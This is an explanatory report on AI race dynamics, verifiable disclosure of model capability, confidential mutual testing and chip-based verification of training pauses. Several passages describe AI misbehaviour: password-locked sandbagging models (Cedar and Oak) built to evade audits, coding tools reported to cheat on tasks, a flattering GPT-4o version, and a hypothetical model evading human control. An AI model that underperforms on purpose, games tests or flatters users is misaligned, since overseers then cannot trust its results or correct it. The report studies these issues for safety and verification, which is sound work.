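An AI developer that is behind in the race can still lose control of a system. If both sides' safety counted equally and neither changed its plans, the chance of disaster in this example would be about 52 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which the loser contributes to the danger, and find that the risk is higher whatever the states know about each other. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it has less reason to be cautious. Lower enmity helps in these races. In the most decisive ones, a laggard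 with an enmity of 0.5 keeps half as much safety as the leader.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they can see their position in a race. The experiment paired 338 participants, who each chose between safe and unsafe development every round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

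The evidence for this is thin. The experiment was designed to test two other hypotheses, and the results supported neither. The effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Setbacks harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm others too. And because every player could see the positions, the experiment doesn't show whether hiding them would have made players more careful.

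Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with two historical examples. They say the missile gap was dangerous because the two sides were far apart without knowing it, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly disclosing what it had. In their account, the launch of Sputnik intensified the race by revealing that the rivals were close. Eisenhower had given little priority to speed, but after the launch he pushed ahead with the delayed American satellite project. A test failed in December 1957, and the United States reached orbit the following month.

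South Africa has been cited as an example of secrecy keeping close rivals calm. It assembled its first nuclear bomb in 1979 without setting off a race, but the example is weak because the superpowers had built nuclear weapons decades earlier and had no need to race South Africa.

### The fear of a German bomb

The officials who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, did not know how far Germany's programme had got. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others stayed worried until after the first test, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who attribute the decision to press ahead partly to uncertainty about Germany's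 progress.

As work on the atomic bomb advanced, extra effort had more effect on who would win the race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much closer extra effort would bring a weapon. Physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the job would take. Spending on the American project then rose, reaching 0.4 per cent of the country's economy by 1944.

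If the Americans could have seen inside German laboratories in 1943, they would have found a small research effort and no programme to build a bomb. The model predicts that this knowledge would have reduced the pressure to take risks, and Einstein's later regret fits that prediction. But if Germany had been close to a bomb, the Americans would have learned this at a decisive stage of the race, and both sides might have cut more corners.

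Learning that Germany was far behind did not stop the Manhattan Project. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who writes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

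By then the United States had other reasons to hurry, including the war with Japan and its growing rivalry with the Soviet Union. American AI companies also have more than one rival, so proof that the Chinese companies were far behind would not end the race among the American companies.

### A calm start and a sprint at the end

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines how the effect of information changes over the course of a race. It models the decision to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can.

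Suppose a working AGI is worth 10 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying costs 1. A hasty system has an even chance of working, and if it fails, each side loses 20 in the resulting catastrophe. Deploying a hasty system first is worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, while letting the rival deploy an equally hasty one is worth −10. So each side rushes, even though it expects to lose 6.

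A worse catastrophe doesn't deter them. The expected loss from it, 10 here, is the same whoever deploys, so deploying first is still better by 4. Tan calls the cases in which a side deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region".

Verification can change the comparison between deploying and waiting. If inspectors confirm that the rival can't deploy for years, waiting is worth 0 for now, because nobody deploys. A side that expects −6 from deploying therefore waits and works on safety. Once the rival is about to deploy, waiting is worth −10 again, so a laggard that learns this has a reason to rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore expects verification to bring stability while both sides are developing AGI, followed by a sprint near the end.

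Tan makes this argument in words rather than in the equations, which compare payoffs at the moment of deployment and leave out what each side knows about the other's progress. The sprint also requires the laggard to have something to deploy, so a wide gap would prevent it.

The danger also depends on the leader's system being no safer than the laggard's. Suppose inspectors could show that the leader had taken its time and that its system was 80 per cent likely to work. Letting the leader win would then be worth −4 to the laggard, which is better than −6, so the laggard would do better to hold back even with no share of the prize. Information about the leader's safety might therefore prevent a sprint that information about its capability would have started. It would have to be convincing, though. Developers, Tan notes, tend to believe their own precautions are better than their rivals', which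 gives each a further reason to go first. Tan's remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat decisiveness as fixed but suggest that it rises as a race goes on. If so, the same inspections could make an AI race safer in its early years and more dangerous in its last months. The rivals may not know which stage they have reached. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger, because a state that believes the race is decisive will cut corners on safety whether or not it is right.

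### Is ambiguity more dangerous than speed?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that differ on what makes the race dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't judge their rivals' capabilities or intentions. They assume the worst and arm themselves, which alarms their rivals in turn. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race that rivals could watch would shorten the period of ambiguity. Kreps also hopes that AGI would help governments foresee how others will react to, say, a blockade or sanctions.

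The Cuban missile crisis does not fit her argument well, because both sides knew who was ahead and still came close to war. It came in October 1962, a year after Gilpatric had told the world that American forces were superior. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for Soviet inferiority.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger, because developers cut corners to get ahead. In 2025, companies gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and people reported that widely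 used programming tools, including Anthropic's, cheated on their tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that the risk of an AI takeover grows when development is very fast and less cautious.

The two essays assume similar levels of transparency. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's test results and the scale of their training runs, even if the methods stay secret. She concedes that a state that opens up may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. Brundage expects "an intermediate degree of transparency" by default. He expects computing power to be easier to estimate than how it is used or which training methods are involved. He doesn't think this is enough to keep a fast race stable.

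Their timelines differ far more. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which could leave rivals guessing about each other for decades. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, unless someone makes a serious effort to prevent it. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, so going faster would shorten it only slightly. METR's strictest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, about 11 hours, is well short of what Brundage predicts but fits his timeline better than Kreps's.

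Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start from misjudgement. Brundage also fears war, including one that automated systems escalate before people can step in, but much of his case concerns accidents and misuse. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues cover only disasters caused by careless development. Disclosure could therefore reduce the chance of a war while pushing close rivals to take more risks with their own systems.

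By 2026 rivals could see a great deal of each other's capabilities, but not enough for Kreps's argument to apply, because companies chose which scores to publish and often kept their best models private. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities of this kind make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It may therefore be hard to have a race that is both fast and visible, because competitors have more reason to hide their capabilities when they are moving fast.

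Companies keep a model private for months, which gives them more time to find faults and so counts against Brundage's evidence on testing. But outsiders can't tell how much of that time companies spend on safety and how much they spend using the model for further research.

His best evidence may be the companies' own rules. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did, so a company that sees a competitor cutting corners has permission to do the same. Similarly, the most reliable finding of Fernández Domingos and Han is that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Players were also more likely to switch to the safe option after their opponent had chosen it, so visible caution might spread as well.

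In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back work on the tools needed to slow development. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. These statements don't measure how much harm speed does, but they put several of the people who set the pace of development closer to Brundage than to Kreps. Each company could now read that its competitors wanted to slow down, but, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, it might still expect a rival to press ahead if it slowed down itself.

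## Can a developer prove how capable its AI is without releasing it?

A company can't convince rivals that its unreleased model is the best just by saying so, and releasing the model would let them copy it. Verifiable disclosure, which means sharing information in a form the recipient can check, might avoid both problems. For example, a developer could let a rival's test run on its model inside a sealed computer that outputs only the score.

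### Why silence looks like weakness

If developers can prove their AI's capability easily and safely, economic theory predicts that they will do so without being asked. Grossman (1981) explained why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague or say nothing but can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number.

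Suppose five AI developers, one at each capability level from 1 to 5, each want rivals to think they are strong. If all five stay silent, rivals can only estimate each one at 3, the average. The developer at level 5 therefore gains by proving its level. The silent developers must then be at levels 1 to 4, so the estimate for them drops to 2.5, and the developer at level 4 gains by proving its level too. That lowers the estimate to 2, so level 3 does the same, which lowers it to 1.5, so level 2 follows. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only level 1 silent, so rivals can infer its level as well.

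The argument only works if outsiders can check a developer's claims with almost no effort or expense. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. "We have the best model" is vague in the same way, while a score on a fixed set of tasks is closer to the diamond's weight.

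In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has many pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. If the buyer has time for only a few, the salesman reports the most flattering ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A rival should be just as suspicious of the scores that an AI company doesn't publish.

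Real people are less suspicious about silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 212 students in New York played a game much like the one with five developers. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. Senders showed more than 97 per cent of the fours and fives, 89 per cent of the threes, 41 per cent of the twos and 6 per cent of the ones. The hidden numbers averaged 1.6, but receivers guessed 2.0 on average, so a sender with a two lost nothing by hiding it.

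Receivers guessed better when Jin and colleagues told them how often senders had shown each number. In another version, receivers learned the true number after every round, and senders moved towards full disclosure. AI rivals seldom get such feedback, because they may never find out what a silent competitor had. The students also had little at stake. A defence ministry that fears a silent rival may overestimate it by much more, as American intelligence did when it allowed for 500 Soviet missiles it couldn't see.

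### Where the chain breaks

A developer may lose more by proving its level than it gains. Suppose the loss equals the benefit of raising its rivals' estimate by 1.6 levels. The developer at level 5 still comes forward, because that raises the estimate from 3 to 5. Rivals then estimate that silent developers are at 2.5, so the developer at level 4 would gain only 1.5 levels by coming forward and stays silent. The developers below it also stay silent, and rivals can't tell levels 1 to 4 apart. Running a test is cheap, so the main loss for an AI company is likely to be any secrets that slip out during the test.

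Rivals may also not know whether a developer has any evidence to disclose. Suppose each developer has an even chance of holding usable proof, whatever its level, and rivals can't tell which ones do. A silent developer may then be strong but unable to show it. Rivals therefore rate a silent developer at about level 2.6, and developers at levels 1 and 2 who do have proof can withhold it. AI developers face this doubt about their rivals all the time, because they don't know which models another company has finished or what tests it has run on them.

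Companies can deliberately add to the doubt. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research on firms that avoid measuring their products' quality so that nobody can demand the results, and on firms that withhold good news because a later silence would look bad. For example, if an AI company published a test result every three months, others would suspect a bad result the first time it skipped one.

A strong side may prefer to hide its strength even when proving it takes no effort. In the bargaining example at the start, a strong A can get 0.7 by fighting. If A proves its strength, B offers exactly 0.7 and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. A gains nothing, so the smallest drawback or risk is enough to keep it quiet. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games in which the side with the evidence doesn't want the other side to know everything, often because the other side would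 then offer it the least it would accept. In some equilibria of these games (outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan), the side with the evidence does worse than if it couldn't disclose the evidence at all.

An inspection that proves a country's strength can also expose its weaknesses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country, A, whose army has a weak point in one of two places. If its rival B attacks the right place, B gains 0.2 and A loses 0.25. If B attacks the wrong place, B loses 0.3. B won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.05 on average. But inspectors who come to measure A's army will also see where the weak point is. B would then offer A 0.7 and attack the weak point too, leaving A with 0.45. A does better by refusing the inspection and fighting, which gives it 0.7.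 So the two sides fight even though A could have proved its strength.

For an AI developer, the weak point might be a training method that is easy to copy, or a security flaw that would let a rival steal the model.

### Disclosure with a condition attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side should disclose information only if the other has committed not to exploit it. In their model, each side appoints a computer program to act for it, and the programs can examine each other before acting. A's program reveals A's strength and weak point only if B's program is bound to offer an agreed split and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, A's program reveals nothing and punishes B, in this case by fighting.

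They prove that this arrangement can sustain any feasible deal that gives each side at least what it could expect if the other punished it as hard as possible. That includes every deal that wastes nothing, so A and B could settle on a split between 0.7 and 0.9.

If A's program discloses only when B's does, and B's only when A's does, the checking never ends. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program simulate the other but, with a small probability, cooperate without checking further. The programs draw on the same random signal, so they both do this at the same time. A cheat can still gain a little, but if that probability is 1 per cent, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

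Under this scheme, each side must be sure that the program it examined is the one that will act, and must show its own program without giving away the secrets inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and the box wipes its contents if one tries to take a secret out. The two programs must also understand each other's commitments and aim at the same deal, which is unlikely if rivals built them separately. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current institution or AI system has these abilities, and offer the scheme as an ideal to work towards.

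This solution to the information problem works only if both sides can bind themselves, which rival governments can't do. A more modest approach is to disclose less. If inspectors could measure A's army without seeing its weak point, A wouldn't need B's promise not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton find that such partial disclosure is sometimes enough for an efficient deal.

### Why a true warning looks like a trick

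Besides proving that its own model is strong, a developer may want to prove that AI is dangerous. Suppose a company finds in private tests that its newest model evades human control. It has good reason to warn competitors who will soon build something similar. But those competitors know the company would also benefit if a false alarm slowed them down.

This doubt can leave a warning with almost no effect on what a competitor believes. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that the company would report a real danger 90 per cent of the time. If the competitor thinks the company would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no danger, a warning raises the competitor's estimate to 67 per cent. If it thinks the company would do so 60 per cent of the time, the same warning raises the estimate only to 14 per cent.

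*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses two companies that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap", where hysteresis means that something stays in its old state well after conditions have changed. Each company fears losing its place, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action. The companies therefore keep racing, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act jointly on safety.

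The paper also finds that a company can undermine trust in all the evidence the two companies share if it shows only its most alarming evidence to strengthen its warning. Milgrom's buyer reacts much the same way to a salesman who shows only his best data. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are nearly able to verify the evidence themselves.

This is a problem for a leader far ahead of the field. Its evidence may come from an AI model that nobody else can build for months, so the competitors with the most time to change course may be the least able to check that evidence. These results come from a theoretical model and don't show how often real companies dismiss a true warning.

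Similar problems have appeared in public debate in 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that AI companies have kept growing while warning for years that their technology could become extremely dangerous, which gives sceptics a reason to doubt their motives. It also quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He could believe every warning and still make this objection, so it is closer to the hysteresis trap than to distrust of the evidence.

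A visible accident would be harder to dismiss as a trick. But Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race by itself, because fear of a worse catastrophe doesn't remove the advantage of deploying first. Tan expects a disaster to help only if it is severe enough to make governments change the rewards, for example by holding developers liable for harm or making the winner share its gains.

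### How a mutual test could run

Suppose an American and a Chinese company agree to test each other's best models. Each could first write half of the tasks and keep them secret until the test, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes devices that would let chips prove how their owners use them, stresses the danger of a model trained to underperform on particular tasks. To show that it hasn't changed its tasks later, each company could register a fingerprint, or hash, of them in advance. This is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

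The companies would then agree on the set-up, meaning the software around the model, the tools it may use, the time it gets and the number of attempts. The set-up can greatly change the score, which is why GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same games. The companies could also decide how to count cheating before anyone sees a score.

Next, somebody has to draw out the model's full ability, which can take better instructions, extra tools, many attempts or additional training. If a high score would win the owner concessions, the owner can do this work, since it knows the model best and wants it to succeed. If the owner would gain from a low score, the rival needs to do it.

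The rival also has to know which model it is testing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that behavioural tests can find faults in a model but can't confirm that it is the version its owner promised to provide. The developer could register a fingerprint of the model's weights, but then someone has to check that the fingerprint matches the weights producing the answers, without showing those weights to the rival.

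One way is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that shields data even from the machine's operator. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how this would work:

1. The chip issues a signed statement of the software it is running, and outsiders check that this is the software they agreed on.
2. The developer encrypts its model with a key that only the protected area can recover, and sends it in.
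3. The protected area decrypts the model and runs the test.
4. One overall result comes out, and the weights and the tasks stay inside.

Limiting the output to one result also makes it harder for the rival to write tasks that reveal secrets about how the developer trained the model. But the audit can run only on smaller models, so it may have to test a compressed copy instead of the full model. Compression usually makes a model somewhat less capable, so the score might understate what the full model can do.

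Companies already sell services like this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and lets outsiders verify which model, software and standing instructions its operators have approved. According to the paper, running large models this way is becoming practical.

However, everyone involved has to trust the chip. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) warns that a flaw in the chip could expose the secrets and undermine the result. Intel, an American company, makes some of this hardware, and a Chinese developer might reasonably fear that the US government knew how to get past its protections.

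A zero-knowledge proof can replace some of this trust. It lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how to apply this to a test. The calculation checks that the weights match the registered fingerprint, runs the model on the tasks, works out the score and compares it with an agreed threshold. The rival receives the score and the proof, but not the weights. The tasks are public in this design, which brings back the risk that the developer has trained on them.

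Such proofs also take a lot of computing. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* reports proofs in under a second, but for small models that work on tables of data, not for leading language models. It cites tests on two older image-recognition models in which protected hardware made the work take 1.05 to 2.13 times as long.

Checks that take less computation prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to detect when someone has swapped the promised model for one that behaves very differently. It also describes a test that compares answers from two separate computers, assuming at least one runs the model correctly. If the answers differ, a referee can find which is right in a number of steps that grows only slowly with the size of the model. Rivals could use this test only if they found two hosts they both trusted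 with the weights.

Finally, the companies need to agree before the test on how to release the results. If a company could withhold a disappointing score, its rival would treat any silence as a sign of a low one. A single score for each model would show who is ahead. Scores by field would reveal more, but might show a rival where to attack or what to copy. The companies could also release only whether each model passed an agreed threshold. That might be safer when the two are close, because in the models of racing by Armstrong and Emery-Xu, rivals who learn that they are nearly tied often take more risks. Releasing both results at the same time would prevent either company from seeing the other's score and then backing out.

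This last step achieves a little of what DiGiovanni and Clifton want, since each side discloses only if the other does. But a sealed computer can't stop a company from speeding up after it reads its rival's score.

Parts of the procedure have worked in practice. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first live test in which the developer kept its weights secret and the testers kept their questions secret. The test, of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, combined encrypted hardware with software that controls what each party may see. One set of questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. Another, made with Singapore's AI safety institute, was designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

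The test shows that a large company can let outsiders examine its model without handing it over. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because the developer was a willing partner, the model was small and Google had already released it, and the questions measured whether the model would produce harmful content rather than how capable it was.

### At least this capable

A good score on a fair test proves that a model can do at least that well, but a poor score may understate what it can do. Neither score rules out the possibility that the developer has a stronger model on another machine.

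How much this matters depends on what the developer wants its rivals to believe. If it wants to look strong, it only needs to prove that its AI is at least a certain level. When Grossman's seller says "at least six", buyers infer exactly six, because a seller with more would have said so. The five developers would still reveal how capable their AIs are.

But if the developers all want to look weak, so as not to alarm their rivals, a capability test can't help them, because it can't prove that a developer is no stronger than it claims. With such proof, the chain would run in reverse. The developer at level 1 would come forward first, rivals would raise their estimate of those who stayed silent, and level 2 would follow. In a capability test, however, the developer at level 5 can submit a model that scores like level 1. A score of 1 might then come from any of the five, so a rival who expects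 this learns nothing, and its estimate stays at 3. Mutual tests are therefore better at settling who deserves concessions than at calming a rival who fears a hidden lead.

Milgrom saw a general form of this problem in 1981. His result assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he called that an extreme assumption. For an AI company, the equivalent statement would be "this is our best model, and it is trying its hardest".

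The second half of that statement is hard to check because a developer can build a model to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models for another team to examine. Three were ordinary, but the other two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the user entered a password. Cedar underperformed on a broad range of tasks, so that comparing its scores in different fields would raise less suspicion. Oak underperformed only on a narrow range, which gave the examiners fewer tasks on which to detect it.

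The builders did not directly train the models to underperform on data from the tasks the examiners received. Keeping test tasks secret therefore may not protect a test from a developer who trains its model to underperform in general.

A fingerprint doesn't help either, because the model in the test can have the same weights as the one the company uses every day. The only thing missing is the password. A trusted chip or a zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm that the declared model produced the low score.

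Examiners can also train the model further to bring out hidden skills, or use probes, which look for signs of holding back in the model's internal activity. Both methods usually require access to the weights, which a confidential test is meant to prevent. The examiners' programs could do this work inside the protected hardware, but if the hardware outputs only a single number, the examiners can't follow up on anything odd the programs find.

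Even a perfect test for sandbagging would cover only the models that the developer submits. A company could submit last year's model and keep its successor in another data centre. Outsiders could at least compare the tested model's fingerprint with that of a model the company sells, but they couldn't do this for a model that only the company's own researchers use. To convince a rival that no stronger model exists, the developer would have to account for the chips that could have trained one.

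## What could inspectors check if rivals agreed to pause or limit training?

Under a pause agreement, both sides temporarily stop advancing AI capability. A looser agreement might only cap the size of new training runs. Under either agreement, each side needs evidence that the other isn't secretly training a stronger model, and most proposals base that evidence on computing power.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for monitoring computing power. Training a leading model takes buildings full of chips that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can restrict who gets the best chips. Inspectors can also count the operations, or single calculations, that chips perform during training. This total is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be. Code, training data and finished models are much harder to track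 because anyone who has them can copy them.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. The smallest banned run would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips to finish in 90 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed bans, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If the chips ran at the same speed, a 90-day run would need about 320,000 of them to reach the highest limit but only about 320 to reach the lowest, and a site with 320 chips is far easier to hide.

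### Declaring and counting chips

Inspectors would first ask each side to declare its chips and their locations. They could check declarations of new chips against factory records, because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If that failed, governments could halt production.

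Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these but leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could finish the 10^26 run in three days, though a site that size would be very hard to hide.

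Inspectors could ask to see the chips rather than rely on shipping papers, which smugglers can forge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Rivals could use a neutral office instead. If 1 per cent of a large stock had gone missing, a request for 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Removing the chips would cause little disruption because data centres already swap out faulty ones. But nobody uses this method for export controls yet, and staff would have to detect serial numbers moved from one chip to another.

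Inspectors can also check a chip's location from a distance. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the owner may have routed the signal indirectly. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check doesn't work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, and someone who extracted its key or took over a server could fake the result.

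In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade group called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the group, privately told a congressman that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location for US government audits. Congress is close to requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

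These measures would test chip tracking on a large scale, but they would only help the US government follow American chips overseas. They wouldn't help China count the chips inside the United States, or help the United States count the chips China makes itself.

### Searching for undeclared sites

The best clue in a satellite image is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it usually has cooling towers or other large water-cooled equipment. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because 1,000 chips can be cooled by the same sort of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

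Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. They base this on a program that looks for data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

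Electricity records can help inspectors find hidden data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in its own country. Inspectors would also need to get the records from utilities, and a government hiding a site could order them to falsify the data.

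Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately hides them, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### How much could a hidden site do?

A secret cluster of 3,000 chips would need about 2.6 years to do the 10^26 operations that 32,000 chips do in 90 days. In that time, other checks might find the cluster, or its owner might give up. But larger clusters finish much sooner, and better algorithms let any cluster reach the same capability with fewer operations. The table shows what happens if algorithms become three times as efficient, which is roughly a year's progress on the historical trend.

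| Hidden chips | With today's algorithms | With algorithms three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.6 years | 10.5 months |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days |

After that year of progress, about 10,700 chips could do the equivalent of the original 90-day run. Satellites reliably find sites only down to about that size, even when the sites aren't concealed. After another year, about 3,600 chips would be enough.

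A cheat might even finish sooner by waiting. If the owner of the 3,000 chips starts now, the run ends in 2.6 years. If the owner waits a year and then uses algorithms three times as efficient, it ends about 1.9 years from now.

These results depend heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. If the agreement slowed progress so that efficiency rose by half each year instead of tripling, the 90-day run would still need about 21,400 chips after one year. The requirement would take nearly three years to fall to 10,000 chips, rather than just over one, and the owner of the hidden cluster would gain almost nothing by waiting. Limiting research could therefore give inspectors more time than improving satellites would.

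### Inspecting declared data centres

Visiting a data centre to count its chips is the most established way to check their location, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective. Inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the declared inventory. But a visit is slow and expensive, and proves only that the chips were there that day.

Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. To detect dummy servers, inspectors can switch the machines on and use each chip's built-in key to verify its identity.

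Inspectors can leave cameras on site or direct a video tour remotely. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each fixed camera in view of another and asking staff to do things they couldn't have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack.

Even perfect inspections of declared sites would not reveal what happens at other sites. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on checking declared nuclear facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. It later began to use a much broader range of information about each country.

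### What are the chips doing?

A rule that all chips be turned off would be the easiest to check, because inspectors could cut the power and confirm that it stayed off. But governments will want to keep using the models they have, so inspectors would have to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks).

Inspectors could classify what chips are doing from outside signs, such as how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. Classifiers of this kind have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. But those tests involved only cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on someone who disguises training as other work. Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation.

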